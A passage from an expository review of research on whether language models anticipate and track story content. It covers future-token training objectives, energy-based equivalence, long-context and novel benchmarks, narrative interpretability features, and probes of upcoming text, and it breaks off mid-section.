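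Four tokens is also a short horizon for a story, often less than a clause. Increasing k to several hundred wouldn't help much, because the exact word at a given distance is almost unpredictable even to a writer who knows the ending. In 2025, Mahajan and colleagues proposed predicting a summary of the future text instead. *Efficient Pre-Training with Token Superposition* (2026) describes two versions. In the first, the summary is a bag of words, which records the words in a stretch of upcoming text but not their order. At the father's order, a model with a long enough window would have to predict that "clock" and "ticking" will appear later, but not where. In the second, another model reads the text from end to beginning, and the original model learns to predict features of its activations. These features can capture more than vocabulary, since the backward-reading model has already read what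 comes next.

Researchers are also studying other objectives. DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, was among the early models trained with a modified form of multi-token prediction, and other proposals have models predict the relative order of upcoming tokens or a concept that spans several of them. Rofin and colleagues mention the Belief State Transformer, a 2025 design by Hu and colleagues, as another attempt to modify the objective. *Efficient Pre-Training with Token Superposition* concludes that predicting representations of future tokens can substantially reduce the data needed for training. That gain in efficiency doesn't show that the models write better plots. A bag of words in particular carries more information about a story's topic than about its arc, since "father", "home" and "clock" could all appear in a story about a reunion or a funeral.

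### The equivalence with models that score whole sequences

Another approach is to leave next-token training alone and ask how much it could achieve in principle. Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, compare next-token models with energy-based models, which give each complete response y to a prompt x a single score R(x, y). The probability of a response is

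p(y | x) = exp R(x, y) / Σ exp R(x, y′)

where the sum covers all possible responses y′. Such a model judges a story only as a whole. To see what this implies for the first sentence, suppose that only four stories are possible and that exp R has these values:

| What the father does | How the story ends | exp R |
|---|---|---|
| Stops the clock | The clock ticks | 8 |
| Stops the clock | The house is silent | 1 |
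| Winds the clock | The clock ticks | 1 |
| Winds the clock | The house is silent | 2 |

Stories that open with the father stopping the clock have a combined weight of 9 out of 12, so that opening has a probability of 0.75. The probability is high because of the stories the opening can lead to.

Blondel and colleagues express this in terms of the score q that a next-token model gives to token y after the text s:

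q(s, y) = r(s, y) + V(s + y)

Here r is the part of the score that belongs to the token itself, s + y is the text with the token added, and V is the logarithm of the sum of exp q over all the tokens that could come next. When y ends the text, V drops out. Each V is computed from the scores of the next step, which include the V of the step after that, so V combines the values of all possible continuations. In the example, the entire score is assigned at the end, so both openings have r = 0. Their values of V are log 9 and log 3, which again give a probability of 9/12 for the first.

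Blondel and colleagues prove that this conversion works in both directions and preserves the probability of every sequence. They also prove that both kinds of model have the same lowest possible loss on any dataset if they can represent any function. In that idealized case, teacher forcing has no disadvantage. Experiments on tiny artificial languages confirmed that transformers of the two kinds reach the same minimum loss, and their losses were similar throughout training.

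They offer this as a reply to Bachmann and Nagarajan. If the best possible next-token model looks ahead, the objective is sound and the difficulty is in reaching its minimum. They cite Frydenlund's *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024), which re-examined the star graph, as evidence that the failure comes from spurious patterns learned under weak supervision. The two positions are compatible. A model with the lowest possible loss would choose the right arm, but the models in the experiment did not reach that loss, partly because of the information teacher forcing gave them.

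The phrase "secretly energy-based" overstates what the equivalence shows about real models, because V need not correspond to anything in a model's activations. The equivalence holds for every next-token model, including Shannon's method of choosing each word based only on the one before it. If the scores q are the logarithms of next-token probabilities, their exponentials always sum to one, so V is zero everywhere and r accounts for all of q.

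Blondel and colleagues acknowledge that the required lookahead would be hard. A next-token model has to judge how well a token fits and also estimate the value of all possible continuations, using only the text so far. Converting a sequence-scoring model into a next-token model exactly takes time that grows exponentially with length. For approximate conversions, they prove that the divergence between the two models' probabilities is at most 2T times the largest error in q, where T is the maximum length, so for the same error per token, the guarantee weakens in proportion to length. A transformer also spends the same amount of computation on every token, however difficult the choice. *Thinking into the Future* (Noci, Bachmann and colleagues, 2026) criticizes both this fixed computation and the need to commit to one token at each step, and proposes a training method called latent lookahead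 in response.

### Post-training on complete texts

The equivalence is more informative about post-training, where developers do score complete answers. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the model writes a response, receives a reward R for it, and pays a penalty for moving too far from the probabilities p₀ it had before. Blondel and colleagues note that the best solution is a sequence-scoring model:

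p(y | x) = p₀(y | x) exp R(x, y) / Σ p₀(y′ | x) exp R(x, y′)

Nobody can sample from this distribution directly, because the sum covers too many responses. Post-training instead adjusts a next-token model to approximate it.

Suppose that before post-training the father stops the clock in 20 percent of a model's stories and winds it in the other 80. Half of the stories with a stopped clock have a satisfying ending, but only a tenth of the others do. If the reward for a satisfying ending multiplies a story's weight by 4, the two openings now have the weights

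0.2 × (0.5 × 4 + 0.5) = 0.5 for stopping the clock,

0.8 × (0.1 × 4 + 0.9) = 1.04 for winding it.

The probability that he stops it rises from 0.2 to 0.5 / 1.54, or 0.325. The opening received no reward of its own, but it became more likely because it leads to a good ending more often. Teacher forcing can't provide this incentive. Here the model wrote the opening, so the reward at the end can change which opening it chooses.

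Post-training still doesn't require the model to represent an ending when it writes the opening. It could instead learn that stories about stopped clocks tend to get high rewards. The reward also has to depend on the plot for post-training to encourage looking ahead to later events. If raters mainly respond to vivid sentences, post-training will favor openings that lead to vivid sentences.

Training on a model's own writing also addresses a separate weakness of teacher forcing, which never exposes a model to its own mistakes. In the standard calculation, which Bachmann and Nagarajan give, a model that makes an error at 1 percent of tokens has a 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 percent, chance of making at least one error in 200 tokens. They stress that this problem is different from the star graph, where the models went wrong at the first step. Here, a model could have a good plan and still fail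 to carry it out because errors accumulate.

Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026), in *Energy-Based Fine-Tuning*, developed a way to train a model on its own generated text without a reward. The model writes continuations, which are converted into numerical features along with the real continuations, and training adjusts the model until the statistics of the two sets match. In their experiments, models trained this way were as accurate as those trained by reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, and they became better at predicting real text. They report that reinforcement learning, by contrast, harms calibration. The method could suit fiction, because no program can check whether an ending is good but there are many human endings to compare with. How much it would teach a model about plot depends on the features. If they capture only style and topic, a model could match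 them perfectly and still write endings unrelated to the beginning.

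## Do models keep track of the story so far?

Next-token training directly rewards tracking a story, but a model may have access to distant text without using it. Early transformers built for long texts made little use of anything more than a few pages back.

### Early long-context models

In *Do Long-Range Language Models Actually Use Long-Range Context?*, Sun, Krishna and colleagues (2021) studied the Routing Transformer, a model with 490 million parameters and a context of about 8,000 tokens. They measured how well it predicted tokens in books published before 1919, given different amounts of preceding text. Its perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, stopped falling beyond about 2,000 tokens of context. When the researchers replaced the text further back than that with a passage from another book, overall perplexity hardly changed. Shuffling the words of the distant text instead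 made the predictions very slightly better.

Distant text did help the model predict a few tokens, mostly ones it could copy, such as a name that had last appeared thousands of tokens earlier. It also helped with chapter numbers. In one novel, "Chapter IV" came 2,300 tokens before "Chapter V", and when the researchers changed the earlier heading to "Chapter V", the loss on the later numeral rose by more than 10. The model could therefore find a distant item and even continue a count from it, but this has little to do with following a plot.

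A year later, *CHAPTERBREAK* (Sun, Thai and Iyyer, 2022) introduced a test that depends more on the story. A model reads up to 8,000 tokens of a book, ending at a chapter break, and is then given six passages. One is the opening of the next chapter, and the other five are openings of later chapters in the same book. The model passes if it assigns the highest probability to the real next opening. Random guessing would be right 17 percent of the time. On the older books, the language models scored between 22 and 36 percent. GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, scored highest, although it could read only about 2,000 tokens. The researchers tested it on a subset of the examples.

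A model with only 87 million parameters did much better, at 52 percent. It was trained to predict a vector that summarizes the next segment of text instead of individual tokens. On fan fiction, a version of this model improved from 31 percent with 256 tokens of preceding text to 46 percent with 8,000. The earlier text therefore contained useful information about what came next, which the ordinary language models failed to use for this task. Part of the gap may come from the scoring. A language model has to assign a probability to the exact wording of 128 tokens, so a wrong opening in common words can score higher than the right one in unusual words. There are also no human scores for comparison, and writers intend some chapter openings to be surprising.

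Chen and colleagues later found that the 2,000-token limit did not hold for Llama 3.1 405B, a far larger model. Its predictions kept improving with many thousands of tokens of earlier text. The early failures were due to particular models and how developers had trained them, not to next-token prediction itself.

### How far the influence of a word reaches

Another way to study the use of earlier text is to change one word and see how far the effects spread. Skrill and Norman-Haignere (2023), in *Large language models transition from integrating across position-yoked, exponential windows*, swapped single words in 600-word passages for other plausible words and recorded how much the activations changed at each later position. In a small version of GPT-2, the size of the change at distance Δ, relative to the change at the swapped word itself, was roughly

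θ(Δ) = c(Δ + 1)⁻ᵃ + (1 − c)e⁻ᵇᐞ

where a, b and c differ from layer to layer. The second term dies away quickly, while the first, a power law, has a long tail. The weight c of the power law rose from 0.11 in layer 1 to 0.27 in layer 11, and its exponent a fell from 1.02 in layer 3 to 0.51 in layer 12. With the higher exponent, the power-law term drops below 1 percent of its starting value by a distance of 100. With the lower one, it still has about 9 percent. In an untrained GPT-2, influence didn't decline with distance after the swapped word, so the pattern comes from training.

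The later layers also responded to sentence boundaries. Skrill and Norman-Haignere joined five unrelated 12-word sentences and removed all punctuation and capital letters. In the later layers of GPT-2 and of LLaMA, a larger model, a word's influence dropped at the end of its sentence. If these layers also organized text into larger units, one might expect a bigger drop at the end of a paragraph, but they found no such difference. They point out that ChatGPT had written the test paragraphs and didn't always change the topic between them. The test may therefore have missed an effect, but the study gives no evidence that the models track scenes or plots.

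Liu and Ding (2025), in *Information Integration in Large Language Models is Gated by Linguistic Structural Markers*, measured predictions instead of activations. They gave 100 words of text to GPT-2 and Qwen2.5, then removed or scrambled everything except the last few words and compared the probabilities for the next word. The difference shrank sharply once the intact words reached back to the start of the current sentence. This boundary effect almost disappeared when the researchers deleted the last punctuation mark, although Skrill and Norman-Haignere had found an effect in activations without any punctuation. A boundary may therefore change a model's activations without much effect on its predictions. When 100 people continued Chinese texts under similar conditions, they also relied mainly on the current sentence, but the boundary had a weaker effect.

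Both experiments average over ordinary words, most of which don't depend on anything far back in the text. The average can therefore show almost no effect of distant text even if a model uses the father's order at the one point in the clock story where it matters.

### Contradictions in short stories

The paired stories of de Langis and colleagues test a model at such a point, as when Mary, a vegetarian in one version and a careless eater in the other, orders a cheeseburger. The researchers compared several ways of telling the coherent version from the contradictory one, using six open models with between 7 and 72 billion parameters:

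| Method | Accuracy across the six models |
|---|---|
| Probe at the end of the critical sentence | 80–96% |
| Probe at the end of the story | 60–82% |
| Perplexity of the critical sentence | 69–88% |
| The model's own rating of coherence | 52–77% |

Asking for a true-or-false verdict instead of a rating didn't close the gap, and reasoning didn't reliably help. Qwen3 8B, which reasons before it answers, rated the coherent stories 1.2 points higher on average, on a scale of 1 to 7, but a version of Llama 8B trained to reason rated them less than 0.3 points higher. Some of the reasoning described contradictions that weren't there. For example, Qwen3 8B's reasoning listed as odd that a character who goes for walks would do additional workouts before and after them.

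This gap between activations and answers is real, but the comparison favors the probe, which the researchers trained on labelled examples and applied at the sentence where the contradiction occurs. To rate the whole story, the model must find that sentence itself and connect it to the earlier passage. It must also decide how much one contradiction should lower the score, and even a person who noticed the contradiction about Mary's cheeseburger might give the story a 6.

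It is less clear what the probe detects, because a contradiction is surprising and the probe might respond to surprise alone. De Langis and colleagues tested this with a third version of the stories, which adds an explanation for the surprising event. In Mary's case, her friend Joan has overheard people talking about a vegetarian and wrongly assumed that they meant Mary. The cheeseburger is then consistent with the story, though a reader has to keep track of who believes what. In the best layer of each model, probes distinguished this version from the contradictory one with only 41 to 64 percent accuracy, where chance is 50 percent. They distinguished the plainly coherent version from the contradictory one with 80 to 92 percent accuracy.

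De Langis and colleagues conclude that the models don't represent coherence robustly and may be responding to learned expectations about stories. But if the probes had simply detected surprise, they should have separated the explained cheeseburger from the one ordered by a woman who never worried about her diet. They couldn't do that either, with accuracies of 43 to 54 percent. The explained version may fall between the other two in the models' activations, perhaps because the misleading description and its correction both had some effect, but it is hard to tell with so few stories. In the experiments with a formerly vegetarian Mary, outdated or misleading descriptions affected human readers too.

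De Langis and colleagues also argue that the models rely on general knowledge more than on what a story has established. Ten of their contradictions violate a setting, as when holidaymakers in a desert get caught in a rainstorm. The other 15 violate a character trait, such as Mary's vegetarianism. Probes generally detected the setting violations more accurately, and those violations raised perplexity more. Human reading times were similar for both kinds.

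The perplexity evidence is weaker than it looks. An earlier version of the paper by de Langis and colleagues gives averages for 18 of the story pairs. For Llama 3.1 70B, perplexity rose from 16.0 to 31.3 when an event violated the setting, and from 6.3 to 11.7 when a character violated a trait. The first increase is larger in absolute terms, but perplexity nearly doubled in both cases. Because perplexity is the exponential of the loss, doubling it adds the same amount to the loss whatever the starting value. Across the six models, average perplexity rose by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2 for traits and 1.5 to 2.1 for settings. The models' predictions therefore worsened about as much when the story contradicted a fact about Mary, which the models could only have learned from the story, as when it contradicted a fact about deserts.

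This is good evidence that models track some facts in short stories and use them to make predictions. It doesn't show that they have a complete, current picture of the situation, and the explained versions give some reason to doubt that the smaller models do.

### Components that respond to stories

A model could also represent the more general fact that a text is a story. Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms*, looked for the parts of three models that respond to this property. They defined a text's narrativity as the average of three ratings, each from 1 to 5, for how prominent its characters are as agents, how clearly it orders events, and how vividly it builds a world. A fairy tale would score high and a set of instructions low.

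The researchers examined attention heads, neurons in the feed-forward networks, and sparse autoencoder features in GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. Attention heads carry out the parallel comparisons in an attention step. Sparse autoencoders are separate networks that break a model's activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. The researchers ran 13,530 short texts from 18 genres through the models and kept each component whose average activity had a rank correlation of at least 0.5 with narrativity. A language model had rated the narrativity of most of these texts, and its ratings agreed well with human ratings where both existed. For the next step, the researchers used 394 other texts, all rated by people.

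They then deleted the selected components and measured how much the loss rose on each text. If the components matter specifically for stories, the loss should rise most on the texts with the highest narrativity. These are the correlations between narrativity and the rise in loss:

| Model | Features deleted | Neurons deleted | Attention heads deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.83 | 0.84 | −0.01 |
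| Gemma-2-2B | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.13 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.27 |

Deleting the same number of randomly chosen components gave correlations between −0.06 and 0.07. The selected features made up from 0.1 percent of the total in Llama to 0.6 percent in Gemma. The correlations measure how consistently the damage affected stories, but not how severe it was.

Deleting the features also changed what the models wrote. Liu and colleagues gave Gemma and Llama pairs of prompts that asked for either a story or an explanation on the same topic. They left out GPT-2 because it couldn't write coherently enough. Two other language models gave the output three narrativity ratings. Deleting the features lowered these ratings by 1.27 to 1.86 points for Gemma and 1.03 to 1.53 for Llama, while random deletions lowered them by at most 0.44. Deleting neurons had a smaller effect, and deleting attention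 heads had hardly any.

The researchers next divided the features into three groups, by whether their activity most closely followed agency, events or world-building, and deleted each group separately. They then asked Llama for a story about repairing a bicycle. Without the agency features, it wrote repair advice, beginning with the need to identify the problem. Without the event features, it wrote static statements about a boy named John, who has a flat tire, can't ride and wants to go to the park. The groups didn't separate cleanly, though. Deleting the agency features damaged the ordering of events more than deleting the event features did, and deleting the world-building features had no selective effect on world-building.

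The result closest to tracking comes from a test in which a model reads a four-sentence story and picks the coherent one of two endings. With no features deleted, Gemma chose correctly 82.7 percent of the time in English and Llama 85.0 percent. Deleting the narrative features lowered Gemma's accuracy by 9.1 percentage points more than random deletions did, and Llama's by 6.4 points more. Gemma's extra loss was 5.0 to 7.6 points in Russian, Chinese and Hindi, even though the researchers had found the features using English texts. Llama showed no clear loss in those languages. On questions about everyday narratives, the extra loss was 2.8 points for Gemma and 1.6 for Llama. On elementary science questions, deleting the narrative features did no more harm than random deletions.

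These interventions are strong evidence that some components help the models process and write stories. But the texts in the study had a median length of 104 words, shorter than the clock story, so the study concerns how story-like a text is, not whether a model follows a long arc. Some of the features may not concern narrative content. Automatically generated descriptions of a few mention only punctuation and the ends of sentences, though one of these features, in Gemma, had a correlation of 0.86 with narrativity.

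A component can also help a model predict narrative prose without carrying any information about the current story's events. Deleting it might lower accuracy on the choice of endings only because the model gets worse at predicting such prose, which would make any two endings harder to compare. To separate these explanations, researchers could delete the components and measure the probability of the ticking after both versions of the clock story's opening, with the clock stopped and with it wound. If the two probabilities moved closer together, the components would be helping the model use the father's order. If both fell equally, the components would more likely be helping it predict narrative prose in general.

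### Emotions so far

Researchers at Goodfire had Llama 3.1 8B read short, simple stories one sentence at a time. After each sentence, they asked it to score the story so far from 0 to 10 for surprise, disgust, anger, happiness, sadness and fear. The scores rose and fell with events in the story.

The researchers also recorded the model's activations at the end of each sentence without asking it anything. Similar emotions had similar activations, and together these formed a curved surface. Each story traced a path along this surface as its mood changed. The researchers report that probes could read the emotions from these activations very accurately. The model was therefore computing something about the mood even when no question required it, as one would expect if the mood helps to predict the next words.

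Such a path, plotted from beginning to end, resembles the emotional arcs that Elkins and Chun drew for novels. But halfway through the story, the model has computed only the first half of the path, and the experiment doesn't test whether its activations already contain any of the second half.

Mood predicts a story's ending less reliably than the omens did. A comedy often looks bleakest just before its happy ending, and a tragedy may have a wedding in the middle. In the clock story, the low voice at the door makes the scene sad and frightening whether the father is dead or delayed. A model could represent that sadness perfectly without having any information about whether he is dead.

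Testing whether the model anticipates the ending would require stories that follow the same emotional course up to the midpoint but end differently. Goodfire also didn't change the activations to see whether the model's later predictions would change. The study therefore supports the claim that the model tracks one property of short texts, but it doesn't show what the model does with that information.

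### Whole novels

In a novel, a model has far more to track, and the relevant facts can be hundreds of pages apart. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (Karpinska, Thai et al., 2024) introduced NoCha, a benchmark based on 67 novels. All but four were published in 2023 or 2024, so models were unlikely to have seen them in training. People who had read the books wrote 1,001 pairs of claims, each with one true and one false claim about the same event or character. A model received the entire book and judged one claim at a time. It got credit only if it judged both claims in a pair correctly, so random guessing would score 25 percent.

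GPT-4o did best, with 55.8 percent. None of the open models beat random guessing. Other readers of the same books agreed with the labels on 97.4 percent of individual claims, which would be about 95 percent of pairs if their errors were independent.

Karpinska and colleagues had annotators decide how much of a book a reader needs to check each of 121 pairs. These are the combined results for six commercial models:

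| Evidence needed | Pairs judged correctly |
|---|---|
| One or two sentences | 59.8% |
| A longer passage | 47.6% |
| The whole book | 41.6% |

One of the harder claims concerns the father of a baby in one of the novels. Chapters set in 1966 reveal that a young woman named Emily was pregnant and that either of two men could be the father. Much later, in the present day, one of the men, John, tells the narrator, Annie, that he is her grandfather. A reader who remembers that Emily's baby was Annie's mother can conclude that John was the father. Gemini Pro 1.5 rejected this true claim because the book never states it outright.

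The drop from 59.8 to 41.6 percent is consistent with a failure to combine distant evidence, and Elkins cites benchmarks of this kind in her argument about long fiction. But only about 15 of the 121 pairs could be checked from a sentence or two, so the 59.8 percent figure is uncertain. The models also did badly on those pairs, although GPT-4 Turbo and others scored close to 100 percent on tests that hide an unrelated sentence in a long document. A fact is evidently harder to find when it is part of the novel's story.

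Irrelevant text caused some of the errors. Karpinska and colleagues tested models on claims about a single story in a collection, giving them either that story alone or the whole book. Claude 3 Opus was as much as 44.5 percentage points less accurate with the whole book. On a shared set of claims, GPT-4o scored 51.0 percent with 50 excerpts chosen by matching words in the claim, which on average made up 17 percent of a book. It scored only 7 points higher, 58.2 percent, with the complete text in order. A correct answer also didn't always mean that a model had followed the plot. The researchers found errors in 17 to 66 percent of the explanations that five models gave for correct answers, depending on the model.

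In *Too Long, Didn't Model*, Hamilton, Hicke and colleagues (2025) tested how long a novel can be before models lose track of it. They used 40 novels, from under 32,000 tokens to more than 128,000, and gave seven models released in early 2025 three tasks: summarizing each chapter in a sentence, giving the last known location of every character, and estimating how much time passes in the story. They had no correct answers written by people, so they compared each model's answers after reading the whole novel with its answers when it worked through the chapters separately.

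They concluded that no model remained stable beyond 64,000 tokens, but the results varied a good deal by task. The similarity between GPT-4.1's two sets of summaries, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.80 for the shortest novels and 0.82 for the longest. For DeepSeek V3 it fell from 0.75 to 0.30, close to what unrelated summaries would score. Identifying characters' locations is a more direct test of tracking, and every model did poorly on it. GPT-4.1 scored between 0.16 and 0.27 on novels of up to 128,000 tokens and 0.09 on longer ones.

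Each score compares the model's answers with its own answers based on separate chapters, so a low score can mean that the chapter-based answers were wrong, and a model that makes the same mistake both ways gets a high score. Familiarity with the books also helped. When Hamilton and colleagues gave the models only a novel's title and author, summary scores fell by about a third and location scores fell almost to zero. A model may have learned roughly what happens in a classic but not where each character ends up.

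The models in both benchmarks are from 2024 and early 2025, and developers have since replaced them with much stronger ones, so the scores can't establish that current models lose track of long novels. They do show that a model can accept an entire novel as input, and retrieve isolated facts from a document that long, without reliably connecting the novel's events.

Both benchmarks also specify what the model should look for. A claim about Emily's baby names the people involved, so a model can search the book for them after it has finished reading. Readers and writers have to notice without a prompt when a new event conflicts with an earlier one. Plot-hole detection tests, such as the one Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov introduced in 2025, require this. Asking whether Mary's story is coherent is a small plot-hole test, and the smaller models often failed to report the conflict even though it had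 already made the critical sentence less probable. A model writing a novel needs that information before it writes the conflicting sentence, when it can still choose something else for Mary to order.

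## How much of the coming text can be read from a model's activations?

A model can track a story without anticipating what happens next. To test for anticipation, researchers measure how much of a model's continuation they can predict from its activations before it writes that continuation. They can recover exact words only a few tokens ahead. They can predict a topic or type of event much further ahead, but it is often unclear whether using the activations works better than predicting from the preceding text alone.

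### The next few tokens

In *Future Lens*, an early test, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) studied GPT-J, the model Bajohr later used to write a novel. Given "Madison Square Garden is located in", GPT-J continues with "New York City". They tested whether the activation vector at "in", from which the model predicts "New", also contains information about "York". They copied the vector into a run of the same model on an unrelated prompt, having tuned that prompt to bring out as much of this information as possible. With vectors from the middle layers, the prediction for the token after next matched the model's original output more than 48 percent of the time. Predicting that token from only the one before it was right 20.1 percent of the time.

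However, the method made prediction easier. For example, the model already had "New" in its input when it had to produce "York". A linear readout of the vector, without the preceding word, was right only about 25 percent of the time at a middle layer. The researchers also tested only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, so the text was easier than average. Accuracy was 95 percent where the model was at least 90 percent confident, but 26 percent where its confidence was below 30 percent.

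Pal and colleagues looked no further than three tokens past the next one. Ma and Rui's 2026 probes on general text already performed close to a baseline at eight tokens. Rofin and colleagues found that the model probably needs much of the information about the next few words to predict the next token anyway.

### Properties of a whole response

A model could still have rough information about distant text, such as its subject or length. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, looked for this information in the activations at the end of a prompt, before the model wrote anything. In one task, the model read the first sentence of a children's story and had to add one introducing a new animal. The researchers kept only continuations with one of the model's four most common animals, in equal numbers, and discarded those that named the animal in the first two words.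 They trained a probe, a small neural network, to predict the animal from the activations. Other probes predicted the length of an answer, the number of steps in a solution to a math problem, and which option the model would choose after a short explanation.

The probes did better than random guessing in eight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Hanna and Ameisen repeated the animal experiment with Llama 3 8B and got F1 scores of 0.6 to 0.7 from every layer but the first. F1 measures classification accuracy from 0 to 1, and random guessing among four animals would score about 0.25. Probes that Dong and colleagues trained on one collection of stories also did better than guessing on another. In four model families, which included models of up to 72 billion parameters, probes predicted animals and lengths better from the larger models in each family, but size didn't explain the differences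 between families.

The probes also predicted an answer's length far better than the models did when asked to estimate it. Estimates from models without post-training barely correlated with the actual length.

When the researchers applied the animal probe at later points in the response, its accuracy fell towards the middle and rose again shortly before the animal appeared. They suggest that a model begins with an overall plan, then concentrates on local wording, and then returns to a clearer plan. But accuracy could also fall because the information stayed in the activations at the end of the prompt, where a probe applied mid-sentence would miss it. The later rise could happen without a plan too, because details such as darting up an oak with an acorn leave few possible animals.

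Hanna and Ameisen object to calling any of this planning. The output of a program that prints 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on is perfectly predictable, but the program doesn't need a plan. To test whether the information found in the animal experiment affects what the model writes, they paired prompts that had led to different animals. They replaced all the activations at the last token of one prompt with those from the other and let the model continue. If those activations determined the animal, the second prompt's animal should have appeared in the first story. It did so less than 10 percent of the time in every model they tested, and in more than 70 percent of cases the original animal stayed.

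After the swap, the model could still attend to the rest of the first prompt while writing. It probably chooses the animal late, using the opening sentence again when it needs one. If that sentence mentions a pond, a probe can guess a duck long before the model has chosen one. Hanna and Ameisen acknowledge that several parts of the activations might carry the choice, in which case an intervention would have to change them all. But they think planning is unlikely because the words before the animal are so generic. In one continuation, a "small, curious fox" runs into a garage, and those adjectives would suit almost any animal.

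Their objection is right about planning, because the probe's success doesn't show that the model uses the information to produce the animal. The objection doesn't rule out anticipation, but the original experiment is weak evidence for it. The experiment compares the probes with random guessing, and a person who read only the opening sentence could also do better than chance.

### The next paragraph and the whole document

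In *Parascopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) tried to recover the content of an entire paragraph before the model wrote it. They had Llama 3.2 3B write articles and other short documents, and recorded its activations at each blank line between paragraphs. They turned these activations into text in two ways. In the first, they inserted the activations into a fresh run of the model with an otherwise empty prompt and let the model write. In the second, they used a linear map to convert the activations into a vector that a separate program could decode into sentences.

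To measure success, the researchers compared each result with the paragraph that the model had really written, using a similarity score based on meaning:

| How the text was produced | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Empty prompt, no activations | 0.20 |
| Activations copied into an empty prompt | 0.43 |
| Empty prompt plus the paragraph's first five tokens | 0.50 |
| Activations decoded through the linear map | 0.55 |
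| Written again from the full preceding text | 0.82 |

The activations at a single blank line were therefore about as useful as the first five tokens of the paragraph. They revealed its subject better than its details. A language model judged that 76 percent of the texts from the linear map were at least in a related field, compared with 4 percent of those from an empty prompt. But only 3 percent shared details of moderate depth with the real paragraph, compared with 79 percent when the model rewrote the paragraph from the full text.

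An empty prompt is an easy baseline to beat. If an article is about Mayan architecture, its next paragraph probably is too, so activations that only identify the topic so far would score well. To measure anticipation, we would need to compare the results with guesses about the next paragraph from someone who has read the article up to the blank line. Regeneration from the full preceding text shows how close such guesses can get, but the guesser is the model itself, and it gets to write the whole paragraph.

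The same group also tried to predict an outline of the whole document from activations at the end of the prompt. The decoded outlines matched the real ones at least moderately in subject 54 percent of the time, but only 24 percent shared even minimal details. Since the prompts described the documents, we would expect a match in subject from a model that had understood its instructions. Decoding the sequence of points would be better evidence that the model represents the document's structure, but this experiment provides little evidence of that kind.

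To find out when information about the next paragraph appears, Pochinkov and colleagues had Gemma 2 9B write pairs of paragraphs on unrelated topics, such as blockchain and Mayan architecture. They copied the activations from successive tokens into an empty prompt and compared the text the model then generated with the original second paragraph. Average similarity was 0.12 for activations from before the blank line between the paragraphs, 0.48 at the blank line and 0.65 after it. They conclude that the model plans fairly little in advance and forms its plan for a paragraph when it reaches it.

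That may be so, but the method favors this result. If the copied activations come from the middle of a sentence about blockchain, the model will continue that sentence. The model might still have information about the next topic that affects its writing only after the paragraph ends.

### How the task changes the horizon

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found that the horizon depends on the task by studying small transformers, some trained on an artificial grammar and others on finding paths through graphs. On the grammar, the information shared between a model's activations before it began to write and its later activations fell to about a fifth of its initial value by ten tokens into the output. On the graphs, the shared information stayed high throughout the path. For short paths with two intermediate nodes, the activations before writing contained more information about the second intermediate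 node than about the first, as one would expect if the model worked backwards from the goal.

Each graph also had two correct paths and a decoy, with no intermediate nodes in common. When a model wrote one correct path, its early activations also contained information about the other. In models with ordinary next-token training, these activations shared 7.6 times as much information with the unused correct path as with the decoy when paths were short, and 1.45 times as much when they were long. The prompt contained the connections for all three paths, so the unused path's presence in the text can't alone explain the difference. The difference suggests that the models had distinguished possible solutions from an impossible one, and it fits the view that a model can represent several continuations before producing one.

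A story is much less constrained than a path with a given goal. Another part of the study used ordinary text, but only to find out which earlier activations were most informative about the next few tokens, and these were the most recent ones. So the graph results show that next-token training can produce a long horizon when a task requires one, but not whether it does so for fiction.

When a model reasons in text, it may write thousands of tokens before it answers. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether the answer can be read from early activations. They used Qwen3 32B and a smaller model they had trained on 12 reasoning and knowledge tasks. In one task, the model has to decide whether a digit occurs an even or odd number of times in a list. A probe for the answer did no better than chance until the model had counted the last digit. Its accuracy was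 51 percent for both models just before that point, and rose to 97 percent for the smaller model and 94 percent for Qwen3 just after it.

This is an extreme case, because someone who has counted all but one digit still cannot tell whether the total will be even or odd. Stories usually give partial evidence, as the omens do. On questions about common sense or general knowledge, where partial evidence also helps, the probes often detected the answer near the beginning. But these early predictions were less accurate than the models' answers when they had to respond without reasoning. Xu and colleagues therefore describe the early signal as a coarse impression of the answer, not the result of a finished plan.

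The probe could also predict the reasoning text itself only a short way ahead. For the specially trained model, the correct token was among the probe's top five guesses more than half the time for the next two tokens, and accuracy then declined on most tasks. Accuracy held up better at longer distances on tasks with very regular solutions, such as counting digits one by one. Later tokens are easier to predict in such solutions, so the probe may succeed there even if the model has not planned ahead.

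This suggests that a model's private reasoning can help it work out a story's ending, not just record one it already had. If models choose plots the way they solve these harder problems, they make much of the choice while drafting. Researchers would need to test that on stories, where many endings are acceptable and none can be calculated.

### What a probe can and cannot establish

Xu and colleagues also found an example of how a probe can be misleading. When the model had to count digits, early activations predicted the length of its reasoning quite well. Longer lists take longer to count, and the list was already in the prompt, so the probe could have relied on the list's length, and its success is not necessarily evidence that the model had a plan. The predictions were much less reliable when the model had to determine whether two points in a graph were connected, a task in which the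 amount of reasoning depended on the path between the points instead of the length of the input.

A probe trained on enough examples can learn such shortcuts itself. Pochinkov and colleagues acknowledge this danger, and note that a probe may also miss information that is there. In their experiments, copying activations into an empty prompt recovered details of moderate depth for 15 percent of paragraphs, compared with 3 percent for the linear map. If they had used only the linear map, they might have concluded that the activations contained hardly any details. Information could also be spread over many tokens, or be in a form that neither method can extract.

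Comparing a probe with a predictor that sees only the text so far guards against shortcuts. But a transformer computes its activations from that same text, so if the probe does better, this shows only that the model has already partly inferred what comes next, in a form that a simple probe can use.

### Upcoming events in a story

Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) made this comparison on stories in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*. They gave four open models, each with 24 to 32 billion parameters, the prompt "Write a long story" and collected 500 stories from each. Another language model, GPT-6 Sol, marked about 12 main events per story. It labeled each event by whether it changed something within a character, between characters or in the world around them, and an event could have several labels. Three people checked a sample of the events and accepted 92 percent by majority vote.

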